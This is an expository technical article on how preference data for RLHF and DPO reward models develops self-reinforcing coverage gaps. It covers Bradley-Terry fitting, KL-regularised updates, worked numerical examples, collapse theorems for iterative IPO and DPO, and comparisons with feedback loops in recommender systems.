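# Self-reinforcing coverage gaps in preference data used to train reward models

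## How comparisons train a reward model, and what coverage means

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. People choose which of two answers to the same prompt they prefer. A second model learns to predict those choices, and the language model is then trained to give answers that the second model predicts people will prefer. The method spread because people can often recognise a good answer more easily than they can write one or define one in a formula. In *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023) credit work from 2017 with popularising the method's present form. By the time of their survey, it was the main way developers adapted large language models before release.

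Most of the answers that people compare come from the language model itself. If the model seldom gives a certain kind of answer, raters seldom see it, so the reward model has little evidence about it and its predictions can be badly wrong. If a prediction is too low, training on it may make the language model give such answers even less often, so the next batch of comparisons contains fewer still. A favourable prediction can instead make the answers more common, so raters see more of them and the reward model's predictions become more accurate.

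The language model being trained is called the *policy* because it serves as a rule for acting. Given a prompt $x$, it assigns a probability $\pi(y \mid x)$ to every possible response $y$. The model that predicts preferences is called the *reward model*.

### One round of training

The policy generates two responses, $y_1$ and $y_2$, to a prompt $x$, and a rater picks one. The record of that choice is a *comparison*. The developers collect many comparisons and use them to fit the reward model, a network that gives each response a score $r(x,y)$. They then adjust the policy so that its responses score higher.

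To get from choices to scores, the developers need an assumption about how the two relate. Nearly everyone uses the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance of preferring one response depends only on the difference between the two scores:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

A response that leads by 1 point in score wins 73.1% of the time, and one that leads by 2 points wins 88.1%. By the same formula, a response that wins a share $w$ of its comparisons against opponents that all have the same score leads them by $\ln\frac{w}{1-w}$, the log-odds of winning.

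Fitting means finding the scores under which the recorded choices are most probable, which is to say the scores that minimise

$$-\sum \ln \sigma\big(r(x,y_+)-r(x,y_-)\big),$$

where $y_+$ is the winner and $y_-$ the loser of each comparison. Only differences enter the sum, so, as Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, adding a constant to every score for a prompt changes nothing. More important here, a response that took part in no comparison does not appear in the sum at all. The data put no constraint on its score, which comes entirely from what the network has generalised from other responses.

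The last step is the policy update. The developers want high scores, but they do not trust the reward model everywhere, so they penalise the policy for moving away from a *reference policy* $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, usually the model as it stood before preference training. The penalty is the KL divergence, the average of $\ln(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over responses drawn from the new policy. They maximise the average score minus $\beta$ times this divergence, and $\beta$ is the penalty strength. The best policy for that objective has a closed form:

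$$\pi_{\text{new}}(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)},$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to one.

The update multiplies each response's probability under the reference policy by a factor that depends on its score. If one response scores 1 point higher than another, the ratio of its probability to the other's is multiplied by $e^{1/\beta}$, which is about 2.7 at $\beta=1$ and about 22,000 at $\beta=0.1$. A response with zero probability under the reference policy stays at zero for any finite score.

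In practice, training moves toward the policy given by the formula in small gradient steps and may not reach it. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) proved in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that this training is slow when the reward model gives nearly equal scores to the responses the policy commonly produces, even if it ranks them perfectly. A rare response adds little to the spread of scores during training, so training may be slow to bring its probability to the value the formula gives.

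### Where the compared responses come from

In *on-policy sampling*, raters compare responses from the current policy. In *off-policy sampling*, the responses come from another source, such as an older checkpoint, a different model or human writers. The distinction matters little at the start of training, when the current policy is the only one, but it matters a great deal later.

A developer can stop after collecting one set of comparisons, training one reward model and updating the policy once. Casper and colleagues point out that the reward model tends to be inaccurate on responses unlike its training data, and that the policy learns to produce just such responses. The usual remedy is to collect new comparisons after further policy training and refit the reward model. Doing this too often wastes labels, but waiting too long lets the policy drift into regions where the reward model's scores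 are unreliable. In the repeated version that Chen and colleagues analyse, each round draws two responses from the current policy, adds the new comparison to a growing dataset, refits the reward model on the whole dataset and updates the policy.

When training repeats in rounds, the policy determines the reward model's training data, which in turn determines the policy through the reward model. *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (2026) treats this feedback loop as a game between the policy and the reward model.

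Direct preference optimisation (DPO) does not train a separate reward model. It solves the closed form above for the score, which gives $r = \beta \ln(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ plus a constant, and substitutes this into the Bradley–Terry fit. The policy then trains directly on the comparisons. Ordinary DPO is offline and reuses a fixed dataset. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) uses an online variant, in which the current policy keeps generating new pairs and a judge model labels them.

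The word "online" can be misleading in this literature. *The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) uses it for methods that sample from the current policy during the update and score those samples with a reward model fitted once, on a fixed set of comparisons. No rater sees the new samples, so the paper's results apply to a single round of collecting comparisons.

### Coverage as a ratio of probabilities

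Coverage describes how well the responses in the comparison data represent the responses on which the reward model will have to be right. The idea comes from offline reinforcement learning, where the learner has a fixed dataset and cannot ask for more. Let $\mu$ be the distribution that generated the compared responses, and let $\pi$ be the policy to be judged. The standard measure is the largest ratio between them,

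$$\max_{x,y}\ \frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\mu(y\mid x)},$$

and a small value means good coverage. If $\mu$ gives some kind of response 2% of the time and $\pi$ gives it 5% of the time, the ratio for that response is 2.5. For a policy that always gives it, the ratio is 50. If $\mu$ never gives it and $\pi$ sometimes does, the ratio is infinite.

A *coverage gap* is a kind of response so rare in the comparisons that the reward model's score for it is unreliable. Whether there is a gap depends on the amount of data as well as the ratio. A kind of response with a 2% share is compared with another kind in nearly 4,000 of 100,000 pairs, which is plenty for estimating its score, but in only about four of 100 pairs.

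Which policy is in the numerator also matters. Covering the best policy can be enough for a cautious learner. *Can RLHF be More Efficient with Imperfect Reward Models?* (2025) relies on a result of this type, that one can use a fixed dataset to compute a policy that competes with any policy the dataset covers well. But a learner that uses its estimates without correction can fail even when coverage of the best option is nearly perfect. Chen and colleagues give an example with two options whose true average rewards are 1 and 0. The dataset contains the better option $N-1$ times and the worse one once, with noisy rewards. Choosing the option with the higher observed average is wrong at least 7.5% of the time, however large $N$ is, because noise can inflate the single observation of the worse option. They describe a correction that subtracts a margin from each estimate, with a larger margin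 for options with fewer observations. The amount of data needed then grows in proportion to the ratio for the best option.

Standard RLHF makes no such correction, so it needs coverage of more than the best policy. Song and colleagues worked out how much more, which depends on the algorithm.

### Why offline DPO needs wider coverage

Song and colleagues take the reference policy as the source of the compared responses, so that $\mu=\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and compare two conditions.

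*Global coverage* requires the ratio $\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$ to stay below a single constant for every policy, including one that always gives the worst available response. The condition holds if the reference policy gives every response at least some minimum positive probability. With $m$ possible responses, the constant must be at least $m$. If every string counts as a separate response, a language model has so many possible responses that the constant is too large to be useful.

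*Partial coverage* (their term is local KL-ball coverage) requires the same bound only for policies within a given KL divergence of the reference policy.

Offline DPO needs the global condition because its loss depends only on responses in the dataset. Suppose there are three responses, and the reference policy gives the first two, which are equally good, a probability of 0.5 each and never gives the third. The reference policy is then already the best policy under the penalised objective. If training lowers the first two probabilities to 0.476 each, both log-ratios, $\ln(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, fall by about 0.05. The difference between them stays at zero, so the DPO loss does not change. The remaining probability, about 5%, must go to the third response, which is not in the data. Since the reference policy never gives that response, the KL divergence becomes infinite. Song and colleagues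 proved that wherever global coverage fails, some policy fits the sampled responses to within a small error and still does infinitely badly on the penalised objective.

A separate reward model with a KL penalty avoids this if its scores are bounded. If all scores lie between $-R$ and $R$, the closed-form update can multiply a response's reference probability by at most $e^{2R/\beta}$, and the KL divergence is at most $2R/\beta$. The third response therefore keeps its probability of zero. Because the update cannot leave the KL ball, coverage inside the ball is enough, and the remaining shortfall is at most proportional to the coverage constant times the square root of the reward model's average squared error. With unbounded scores, the same three responses would make RLHF fail too, as Song and colleagues acknowledge, but developers commonly clip or normalise scores.

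The guarantee is narrow. With $R=3$ and $\beta=0.1$ it permits a KL divergence of 60, and Song and colleagues warn that ratios can be exponentially large even when the divergence is bounded, so they have to assume that the constant is reasonably small. *Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF* (2024) gives a bound under partial coverage in which the number of samples grows in direct proportion to that constant. The "best policy" in the theorem is also only the best under the penalty. If the reference policy never gives some excellent response, the best penalised policy never gives it either, and its absence doesn't count as a loss in the theorem. Partial coverage therefore protects against responses that the reward model overrates for lack of data, but it doesn't help find good responses that the reference policy never gives.

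Song and colleagues also tested the explanation by adding a KL penalty to DPO, computed on fresh, unlabelled samples from the current policy. On a summarisation task with a 2.8-billion-parameter model, the win rate as judged by GPT-4 rose from 44.4% to 50.5%, and the KL divergence from the reference policy fell from about 69 to about 49. Both changes fit the theory, but the hybrid still did worse than full RLHF. Song and colleagues suggest that a separate reward model may also generalise better.

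A coverage gap is defined by kinds of response rather than individual strings because models generalise between similar responses. In a synthetic test by Song and colleagues, 100 responses shared 16 underlying features, and the comparisons included only 50 of the responses. Training with either DPO or a reward model raised the probability of the best response, which was not among the 50, because it shared features with responses that were. When the researchers removed the shared features, DPO raised the average probability of unseen responses regardless of their quality. A response that no rater has seen may therefore be well covered if it resembles others that raters have seen, but in a real network nobody can tell in advance which responses are similar in the relevant way.

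### A rare response over two rounds

Suppose the policy gives a certain kind of response, C, 2% of the time. C is truly better than the other responses by 1 point on the Bradley–Terry scale, so it wins 73.1% of its comparisons with them. The developers draw 100 pairs of responses.

A pair carries information about C only if exactly one of its two responses is C. This has probability $2 \times 0.02 \times 0.98 = 0.0392$, giving an average of 3.9 useful pairs. We assume there are four. The reward model sets the difference in reward between C and the other responses to the log-odds of C winning in those four comparisons, and the policy updates from its current state with $\beta=1$.

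| C's wins out of 4 | Chance | Estimated lead of C | C's new share | Useful pairs in the next 100 | Chance of no useful pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5% | −3 (capped) | 0.1% | 0.2 | 82% |
| 1 | 5.7% | −1.10 | 0.7% | 1.3 | 26% |
| 2 | 23.2% | 0 | 2.0% | 3.9 | 2% |
| 3 | 42.0% | +1.10 | 5.8% | 10.9 | under 0.01% |
| 4 | 28.6% | +3 (capped) | 29% | 41 | practically none |

The cap affects only the first and last rows. Without it, four results that all went one way would give C a lead of plus or minus infinity.

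With one win, C's estimated lead is $\ln\frac13$. Its weight falls from 0.02 to 0.0067, against 0.98 for the rest, which gives it a share of 0.7%. The next 100 pairs will then include about 1.3 useful ones, with a 26% chance of none. With exactly three wins, C's share rises to 5.8%, close to the 5.3% a perfect reward model would give it, and the next round will include about 11 useful pairs. Although C is better than the rest, the reward model scores it lower about 6% of the time, higher about 71% of the time, and level the remaining 23%. A level score still underrates C and leaves its share at 2%.

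The coverage ratio for a policy that always answers with C starts at 50. It rises to 148 if C wins one of four comparisons and falls to about 17 if C wins three. The sampling rule is the same in both cases, so the difference comes from two rater decisions.

C can still recover after the bad branch. Suppose a round without useful pairs leaves C's share unchanged. Starting from 0.7%, C's share rises in the second round about half the time and stays the same about 36% of the time, mostly because no useful pair turned up. It falls further about 13% of the time. On these numbers, the gap for any one kind of response is clearly more likely to close than not. But a policy has many rare kinds of response across its prompts, and among a hundred like C, about six would have the wrong sign after the first round.

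Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2024), in *Iterative Data Smoothing*, give the closest published parallel, with the roles reversed. Their dataset compares the best of three options with the second 1,000 times and with the third only once. The best option leads both others by 1 point, so it loses the single comparison 27% of the time. The unbounded fit then puts the third option infinitely far ahead, and the policy converges on it. They trace the damage to the imbalance in the data. With a fixed sampling distribution and unlimited comparisons, the fit does converge to the true scores, provided that the Bradley–Terry assumption holds. (Where it fails, which pairs the developers sample matters even with unlimited data.)

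Within a single round, overrating a rare response, as in that example, is the more visible danger. Over repeated rounds, underrating is harder to correct. The policy gives an overrated response more often, so raters see it and can mark it down. It gives an underrated response less often, so the evidence that would correct the score arrives slowly or not at all. Outside language models, statisticians call this the hot stove effect, after the cat that burns itself once and never sits on a stove again, even a cold one. *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* (2024) analyses a simple case in which a learner takes fewer further samples after a bad first impression than after a good one. The further samples correct overly good impressions more than overly bad ones, so the average belief ends up too low, although the bias disappears as samples accumulate. *Why Adaptively Collected Data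 Have Negative Bias* (2017) adds that a greedy learner, which always samples whatever looks best so far, can stay stuck on an inferior option. In RLHF, according to Casper and colleagues, features that the reward model overrates become more common in the feedback data, while underrated ones disappear.

The sizes in the table depend on assumptions that may not hold in real pipelines, such as the penalty strength. A weak penalty makes the changes in both branches much larger. At $\beta=0.1$, a single win in four would cut C to about one response in 2.9 million, and three wins would raise it to 99.9%.

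Another is using the last policy as the reference. If the original policy stays the reference throughout, each update starts from C's original 2% share, and C returns to that share in any round where the reward model treats it as average.

The example also uses only the latest round's comparisons. Pooling all rounds, as in the scheme that Chen and colleagues analyse, would keep the first four results, but their share of the data would shrink as new ones came in. Theorists have proved that coverage improves from one round to the next under suitable conditions, so the loop does not inevitably lead to the bad outcome in the example.

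### Why validation pairs from the same policy miss the gap

Developers normally hold back some comparisons and check how often the reward model agrees with the raters on them. This check mostly misses the error about C, because accuracy is an average over some distribution of pairs. Razin and colleagues define accuracy this way, and they warn that it may mislead when the policy's own outputs differ from the test pairs.

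Suppose that, in the branch where C won one comparison in four, the reward model agrees with raters on 73.1% of all pairs that do not set C against something else. It should also agree with them on 73.1% of the pairs that do, but it has the order backwards and agrees on only 26.9%. Those pairs make up 3.9% of a validation set drawn from the same policy as the training data, so the error lowers overall accuracy by 1.8 points, from 73.1% to 71.3%. With 1,000 validation pairs, the standard error is 1.4 points. The developers would need about 2,400 pairs for the loss to reach two standard errors, and they would also need to know that 73.1% was the figure to expect, which they do not. Casper and colleagues cite agreement rates of 63% to 77% among annotators and between annotators and researchers, so a reward model at 71% looks normal.

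The error is harder to detect in the next round. C's share is now 0.7%, and the useful pairs make up 1.3% of a fresh validation set. If the reward model still ranks C the wrong way round, the error lowers accuracy by only 0.6 points. Measured accuracy has risen from 71.3% to 72.5% although the reward model has learned nothing about C, and detecting the remaining loss would take more than 20,000 pairs. A validation set in which half the pairs involved C would show a loss of 23 points, but to build one, the developers would already have to suspect a problem with C and get examples of C from somewhere other than ordinary sampling.

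*Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Clinical Agents* (2026) describes a similar case in medicine, though it involves a policy rather than a reward model. The agent's supervised training kept only 30% of the high-risk examples. The agent did well on aggregate measures but handled high-risk patients unreliably. Of the 200 test cases, 14 were high-risk.

Other evidence shows that a reward model's accuracy on a fixed set of pairs is a poor guide to how it performs in training. Raychev and colleagues compared judge models that reason before giving a verdict with judges that answer directly. The reasoning judges were more accurate on a fixed validation set at every size. But when the judges supplied preferences for training creative-writing policies, the direct judges led to the better policy in seven of eight matched settings, as rated by a larger model standing in for human raters. The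 two kinds of judge had also been trained with different methods, so the result does not isolate a cause or show that rare responses caused the mismatch. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) offers one reason for such mismatches, which is that ordinary accuracy counts all ranking errors equally, although some do great harm in training and others do none. Weighting errors by their harm usually improved the correlation between accuracy and the trained model's quality, but the correlation could still be weak.

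A public benchmark does not solve the problem, since its pairs come from other models. *RewardBench 2* (2025) found that reward models scoring anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 on its benchmark trained policies of similar quality. Results dropped sharply when the reward model had started from a different base model than the policy, or had trained on different prompts from those used in policy training. Casper and colleagues argue that without labelled validation pairs from the regions the policy is exploring, developers will have trouble noticing that the reward model has gone wrong there. For C, even those pairs are not enough, because the policy is moving away from C and validation pairs that follow the policy will move away too.

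## The case that sampling from the policy widens the gaps

Response C could lose its share because a few noisy comparisons misled the reward model. But in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, Chen, He and colleagues (2026) prove that repeated training can remove almost all variety from the policy even without noise, when the developers know exactly how often raters would prefer each response to each other one. If that happens in practice, more labels and better raters will not keep the rarer responses in the data.

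### The update and its three settings

The analysis centres on identity preference optimisation (IPO), which, like DPO, trains the policy directly on comparisons. IPO does not assume the Bradley–Terry model. Where RLHF uses a response's score, IPO uses its average win rate. For $K$ possible responses to one prompt, let $P_{ij}$ be the chance that raters prefer response $i$ to response $j$, and let $\mu$ be the distribution from which the developers draw the responses to be compared. The average win rate of response $i$ against these opponents is its Borda score,

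$$w_i=\sum_j \mu_j P_{ij},$$

where a response that meets itself wins half the time. The best policy under a KL penalty is then

$$\pi_{\text{new}}(i)\ \propto\ \pi_{\text{ref}}(i)\,e^{\beta w_i}.$$

This has the same form as the RLHF solution, but $\beta$ is now the reciprocal of the penalty strength, so a larger $\beta$ means a larger update. If one response wins 60% of the time and another 40%, an update with $\beta=4$ multiplies the ratio of their probabilities by about 2.2.

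Two more settings apply when the developers repeat the update. The first, $\alpha$, is how far the reference follows the current policy. The reference in round $t$ is proportional to $\pi_t^{\alpha}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}^{1-\alpha}$, so the original reference stays in place at $\alpha=0$, and the latest policy replaces it every round at $\alpha=1$. The second, $\lambda$, is the on-policy share of sampling. The developers draw responses from $\lambda\pi_t+(1-\lambda)\pi_0$, where $\pi_0$ is a fixed source such as a frozen older model. In practice, developers both update the reference and sample from the current policy, and Hugging Face's open-source training library supports a moving reference.

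Taking logarithms shows how the settings work together. For any two responses $i$ and $j$,

$$\ln\frac{\pi_{t+1}(i)}{\pi_{t+1}(j)}=\alpha\ln\frac{\pi_t(i)}{\pi_t(j)}+(1-\alpha)\ln\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(i)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(j)}+\beta\,(w_i-w_j).$$

After each round, the new log-ratio is $\alpha$ times the policy's current log-ratio, plus $1-\alpha$ times the original log-ratio, plus $\beta$ times the difference in win rates. Sampling affects the log-ratio only through the win rates.

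### What tilted sampling does in one round

Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, the best, the middle and the worst, spaced 1 point apart on the Bradley–Terry scale.

The difference between the best response's win rate and the middle one's depends on the opponent. Against the middle response, the best wins 73.1% of the time and the middle wins 50%, a difference of 23.1 points. The difference is the same against the best response, but only 15.0 points against the worst, because both usually beat it. If the developers sample the three opponents equally, the average difference is 20.4 points. If they sample the best, middle and worst in proportions of 61%, 27% and 12%, it rises to 22.1, and the update pushes the best and middle responses further apart.

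Chen, He and colleagues prove this in general for preferences that are *strongly transitive*, meaning that the responses can be ordered so that, whenever $i$ ranks above $j$ and $j$ above $k$, response $i$ beats $k$ at least as often as $i$ beats $j$ and at least as often as $j$ beats $k$. All Bradley–Terry preferences qualify. Tilting the sampling towards higher-ranked responses then enlarges the learned difference between two responses, provided that, for every $m$, the top $m$ opponents separate the two at least as well on average as all the opponents do. When this condition fails, the difference can shrink. In the three-response example, the same tilt reduces the difference between the middle and the worst from 20.4 points to 18.1.

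The proviso holds among the good responses when a prompt has a few good responses and a long tail of bad ones, which describes a language model's options fairly well. For example, if ten of 10,000 responses are good and the rest are at least 5 points behind, the proviso holds for any two good responses more than about 0.06 points apart.

The result applies less well to ordinary reward models. Chen, He and colleagues also prove that DPO reaches the same solution under every sampling distribution that includes all the responses, if and only if the preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly. A separate reward model fitted to exact preference probabilities minimises the same loss, so the same is true of its scores. The few-good-responses case above follows the Bradley–Terry model, so changing the sampling in this way would not change those scores. The amplification there comes from IPO's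 use of win rates, which differ little between two good responses when the opponents are weak. Real preferences surely depart from the Bradley–Terry model, but the theorem for DPO in that situation is weaker. It shows that a weighted average of the learned differences shrinks when the sampling shifts slightly towards uniformity or towards the lowest-scoring response.

Without strong transitivity, sampling can change the order of responses as well as the distances between them. Suppose response A beats every other response, but only 51% of the time, while response B beats everything ranked below it 99% of the time. If the developers mostly sample the third-ranked response, C, as the opponent, IPO ranks B first, because B beats C 99% of the time and A beats C only 51% of the time. If they mostly sample A, IPO ranks A first, because every other response loses to A more often than not. So sampling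 good responses more often can also correct the ranking.

### Four rounds with three responses

The results are more worrying when the process is repeated. The table shows how the three responses change from an equal start with $\alpha=1$, $\lambda=1$ and $\beta=4$. With these settings, the latest policy is both the reference and the only source of responses.

| After round | Best | Middle | Worst | Pairs in the next 100 that compare different responses |
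|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 67 |
| 1 | 61.1% | 27.0% | 11.9% | 54 |
| 2 | 81.9% | 14.9% | 3.2% | 31 |
| 3 | 92.5% | 6.8% | 0.8% | 14 |
| 4 | 97.0% | 2.8% | 0.2% | 6 |

After four rounds, 94 of every 100 pairs would compare a response with itself, and about 1 in 300 pairs would compare the worst response with a different one.

Chen, He and colleagues prove that with $\alpha=1$ and strongly transitive preferences, the policy's entropy (a standard measure of its variety) falls to zero and the best response takes all the probability. They assume that neighbours in the ranking differ in how often they beat at least one opponent. This happens because each round at $\alpha=1$ adds $\beta(w_i-w_j)$ to the log-ratio, and no term offsets this addition.

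With $\alpha$ below 1, the original reference pulls the policy back in each round, and the policy stops short of total collapse. According to the theorem, the degree of concentration depends on $\beta\lambda/(1-\alpha)$. From some round onwards, the share of the best response is at least

$$1-\frac{1}{e^{\beta\lambda\delta/(2(1-\alpha))}-1},$$

where $\delta$ is $1-\lambda$ times the smallest difference in win rate between neighbours in the ranking, measured against opponents from the fixed source $\pi_0$. The authors conclude that a reference that follows the policy, larger updates and more on-policy sampling all push towards concentration.

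### How much of the collapse comes from on-policy sampling

The claim about on-policy sampling matters most for coverage but has the weakest support. The bound contains the product $\lambda(1-\lambda)$, because $\delta$ also has a factor of $1-\lambda$. It is therefore strongest at $\lambda=0.5$ and uninformative near $\lambda=1$, the fully on-policy case. In the three-response example with $\alpha=0.9$, $\beta=4$ and an even fixed source, the bound at $\lambda=0.5$ guarantees the best response a share of at least 44%, while its actual final share is above 99.9%. At $\lambda=0.99$ the guaranteed share is below zero.

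The other factor $\lambda$ looks like a slip. It enters in the appendix, in a step that multiplies the difference in win rates by $\lambda$, which the update itself does not do. Without it, setting $\pi_{t+1}=\pi_t$ in the logarithmic form gives the long-run log-ratio directly:

$$\ln\frac{\pi(i)}{\pi(j)}=\ln\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(i)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(j)}+\frac{\beta}{1-\alpha}\,(w_i-w_j).$$

The quantity in charge is $\beta/(1-\alpha)$, and the parallel theorem for DPO in the same paper indeed has no $\lambda$ in that place. On-policy sampling can still affect the outcome by changing the win rates, but in the three-response example the effect is small. These are the long-run shares of the best response with $\beta=4$ and an even reference:

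| $\alpha$ | All opponents from a fixed, even source ($\lambda=0$) | All opponents from the current policy ($\lambda=1$) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 61.1% | 62.0% |
| 0.5 | 81.0% | 83.0% |
| 0.9 | 99.97% | 99.99% |
| 1 | 100% | 100% |

The share rises by at most 2 points from the left column to the right, but from about 60% to 100% down the rows. Here the moving reference causes the collapse, even if raters never see a response from the current policy.

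On-policy sampling can even preserve variety. Change the example so that the best and the middle response draw 50:50 when they meet, and the best shows its superiority only against the worst, which it beats 88.1% of the time against the middle's 73.1%. The preferences are still strongly transitive. With $\alpha=1$, $\beta=4$ and a fixed, even source of opponents, the best response eventually takes everything. With fully on-policy sampling, the worst response all but disappears within a few rounds, and with it goes the only opponent that could tell the other two apart. The policy settles at about 58% for the best and 42% for the middle. (The proof of total collapse requires $\lambda<1$, so this does not contradict it.)

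The policy looks more varied under on-policy sampling because the developers have lost the comparisons that would have shown one response to be better. A developer who monitored only the entropy would mistake this coverage gap for a good sign.

Chen, He and colleagues recommend a lower $\lambda$ and a firmer anchor to a fixed reference. They also say that a more diverse reference or a diverse fixed source cannot fundamentally prevent concentration, because the influence of anything static fades geometrically from round to round. These two statements are hard to reconcile, and the second is wrong for $\alpha<1$. The influence of the policy that training started from does fade, but the original reference comes back with weight $1-\alpha$ in every round, and the long-run formula contains it in full. If the reference makes the middle response ten times as likely as the best, with $\lambda=0$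 the final ratio of middle to best is exactly ten times what an even reference would give. The fixed source's influence does not fade either, because it supplies the same share of the sampled responses in every round.

Strong transitivity better explains why a diverse source of opponents fails to stop concentration. Under this condition, the best response has the highest win rate against any mixture of opponents, so a new mixture can change the size of its advantage but cannot reverse it. Lowering $\lambda$ is sound advice for a different problem, which arises when the preferences have no consistent order.

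### Preferences that run in a circle

Suppose raters prefer A to B, B to D and D to A, each time with probability $\tfrac12+a$. When the policy produces mostly A, responses are mostly compared with A, so D has the highest win rate. The policy then moves towards D, which gives B the highest win rate, and then towards B, which gives A the highest win rate again.

Chen, He and colleagues prove that the policy circles like this, and does not settle at equal shares, whenever

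$$\alpha^2+\frac{a^2\beta^2\lambda^2}{3}>1,$$

with an even reference and an even fixed source. Here the factor $\lambda$ belongs in the formula, because the circling depends on the opponents changing with the policy. If each preference is worth 1 point on the Bradley–Terry scale, so that $a=0.231$, a fixed reference ($\alpha=0$) allows $\beta\lambda$ to reach about 7.5 before the circling starts. At $\alpha=0.9$ the limit is about 3.3, and at $\alpha=1$ any on-policy sampling is too much. For DPO the limits on $\beta\lambda$ are a quarter as large.

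They also give a condition under which the policy converges to a single end state from every starting point, whatever the preferences:

$$\alpha+\frac{\beta\lambda}{2}\,\lVert P-\tfrac12\rVert_2<1.$$

Subtracting one half from each entry in the table of preference probabilities gives a matrix, and the last factor is the most that this matrix can stretch a vector. For the circle above it is 0.4, so with a fixed reference the condition guarantees convergence up to $\beta\lambda=5$. Between 5 and 7.5 neither result applies. The condition gets much stricter if only the number of responses, $K$, is known, because the factor can be as large as $(K-1)/2$. With 1,001 responses and a fixed reference, $\beta\lambda$ would have to stay below 0.004.

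Convergence can leave little variety. At $\lambda=0$ the condition holds for every $\alpha$ below 1, including the setting in the table where the best response ends with 99.97%.

### The HelpSteer simulations

To see whether this happens with realistic preferences, Chen, He and colleagues used HelpSteer, an Nvidia dataset of 35,331 responses, each scored separately for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. For each prompt with at least four responses, they picked four at random, which gave 7,497 sets. For every pair in a set, they chose one of the five qualities at random and applied the logistic function to the difference in scores to get a preference probability. They kept the 4,924 resulting matrices that were strongly transitive and the 118 that had a cycle. They then ran the update for 3,000 rounds on each matrix, starting from equal shares.

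On the transitive matrices, the final entropy fell sharply towards zero as $\alpha$ or $\beta\lambda$ increased. In one worked example, the policy put all its probability on the best response at $\alpha=0.95$. On the cyclic matrices, increasing either setting produced larger oscillations on average, though results varied a good deal between matrices.

The researchers held $\lambda$ at 0.5 in these runs and varied $\beta\lambda$ by varying $\beta$, so the runs do not test the effect of on-policy sampling. In an appendix, they varied $\lambda$ separately. On the cyclic matrices, more on-policy sampling made the oscillations stronger, as the theory predicts. On the transitive matrices, it slightly raised the final entropy with both IPO and DPO, which is the opposite of the stated conclusion. Ties may explain this result. If two responses have the same mark on the chosen quality, they tie when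 compared, and on-policy sampling can then preserve both, as in the modified example above.

The matrices also differ from real comparison data, because nobody compared the responses in pairs and the cycles come from switching between qualities at random. The "policy" in each run is a list of four probabilities, not a language model. The simulations show that the formulas behave as the theorems predict on matrices with realistic marks, and that total collapse does not require carefully chosen numbers.

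For the worked examples, the researchers replaced the exact probabilities with estimates from five simulated votes per pair, and the same patterns appeared. But they drew the votes once, before the first round, and gave every pair five votes no matter how rarely the policy produced the two responses. This separates the effect of noise from the effect of the loop, as they intended, and it also removes the mechanism by which a coverage gap would form.

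### Lost comparisons and wrong scores

The assumption of exact knowledge both strengthens and limits the argument. In this model, a response whose share has fallen to one in a billion still has an accurate win rate, so its share will rise again if it is better than its rivals. Response C would gain in every round. Under strong transitivity, the ranking stays correct throughout and the policy moves towards the response that raters like most, which is what the developers wanted for a question with one correct answer.

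As the policy's responses become less varied, developers lose comparisons involving the responses that disappear. In a real pipeline, they have to estimate preferences from such comparisons, so they gain no new evidence about a response that has stopped appearing. The theorems therefore establish one half of the loop, in which training makes some responses too rare to compare. They do not show that the reward model then scores those responses wrongly, or that its errors drive the next update.

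How much the loss matters depends on which responses disappear. Losing clearly bad ones matters little as long as the reward model still scores them low. Losing one of two nearly tied responses is more troubling. If raters prefer one of two good answers 51% of the time, a policy with $\alpha=1$ ends up giving only that one, although almost half of the raters' choices went to the other. At $\beta=4$, however, the log-ratio grows by only 0.04 per round, so the policy needs about 55 rounds to go from an even split to giving the preferred answer 90% of the time. The split would barely change in a pipeline with a handful of rounds, unless its updates were far larger. With only two responses, the choice of opponents makes no difference, so on-policy sampling does not cause this loss either.

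### Recommender systems and curated retraining

Recommender systems have had a similar feedback loop for longer. They choose what to show people and then train on their clicks, so they learn from behaviour that their own earlier choices have shaped. Researchers call this algorithmic confounding. In the simulations in *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (2017), it made users' behaviour more alike without making the recommendations correspondingly more useful. *T-RECS* (2021), which presents a tool for repeating such simulations, specifies that users became more alike than they would have been if each had received the items that suited them best.

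In *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019) simulated a single user who sees five items at a time and whose interest in an item shifts slightly with each click or missed click. Under every recommendation method except random selection, four of the five tested, the items shown soon narrowed to about five. A system given the user's exact interests narrowed faster than systems that had to learn them, so here too the narrowing did not depend on imperfect knowledge of the user. Adding random exploration was an unreliable remedy because it could help the system find the items the user would become most attached to. A steady supply of new items worked better. The comparison with RLHF is limited because the user's tastes change in this simulation, whereas Chen, He and colleagues keep the raters' preferences fixed.

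The theory of generative models retrained on their own output is closer. In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024) consider a model that produces several candidates, from which a user picks one by a Bradley–Terry rule extended to several options. The next model trains only on the picks. They prove that the average reward rises every round until all the probability lies on the highest-reward responses the first model could produce. When the user chooses among very many candidates, $t$ rounds are equivalent to one round of RLHF with a penalty of strength $1/t$ on distance from the starting point. The case $\alpha=1$ works the same way, with each round in effect weakening that penalty.

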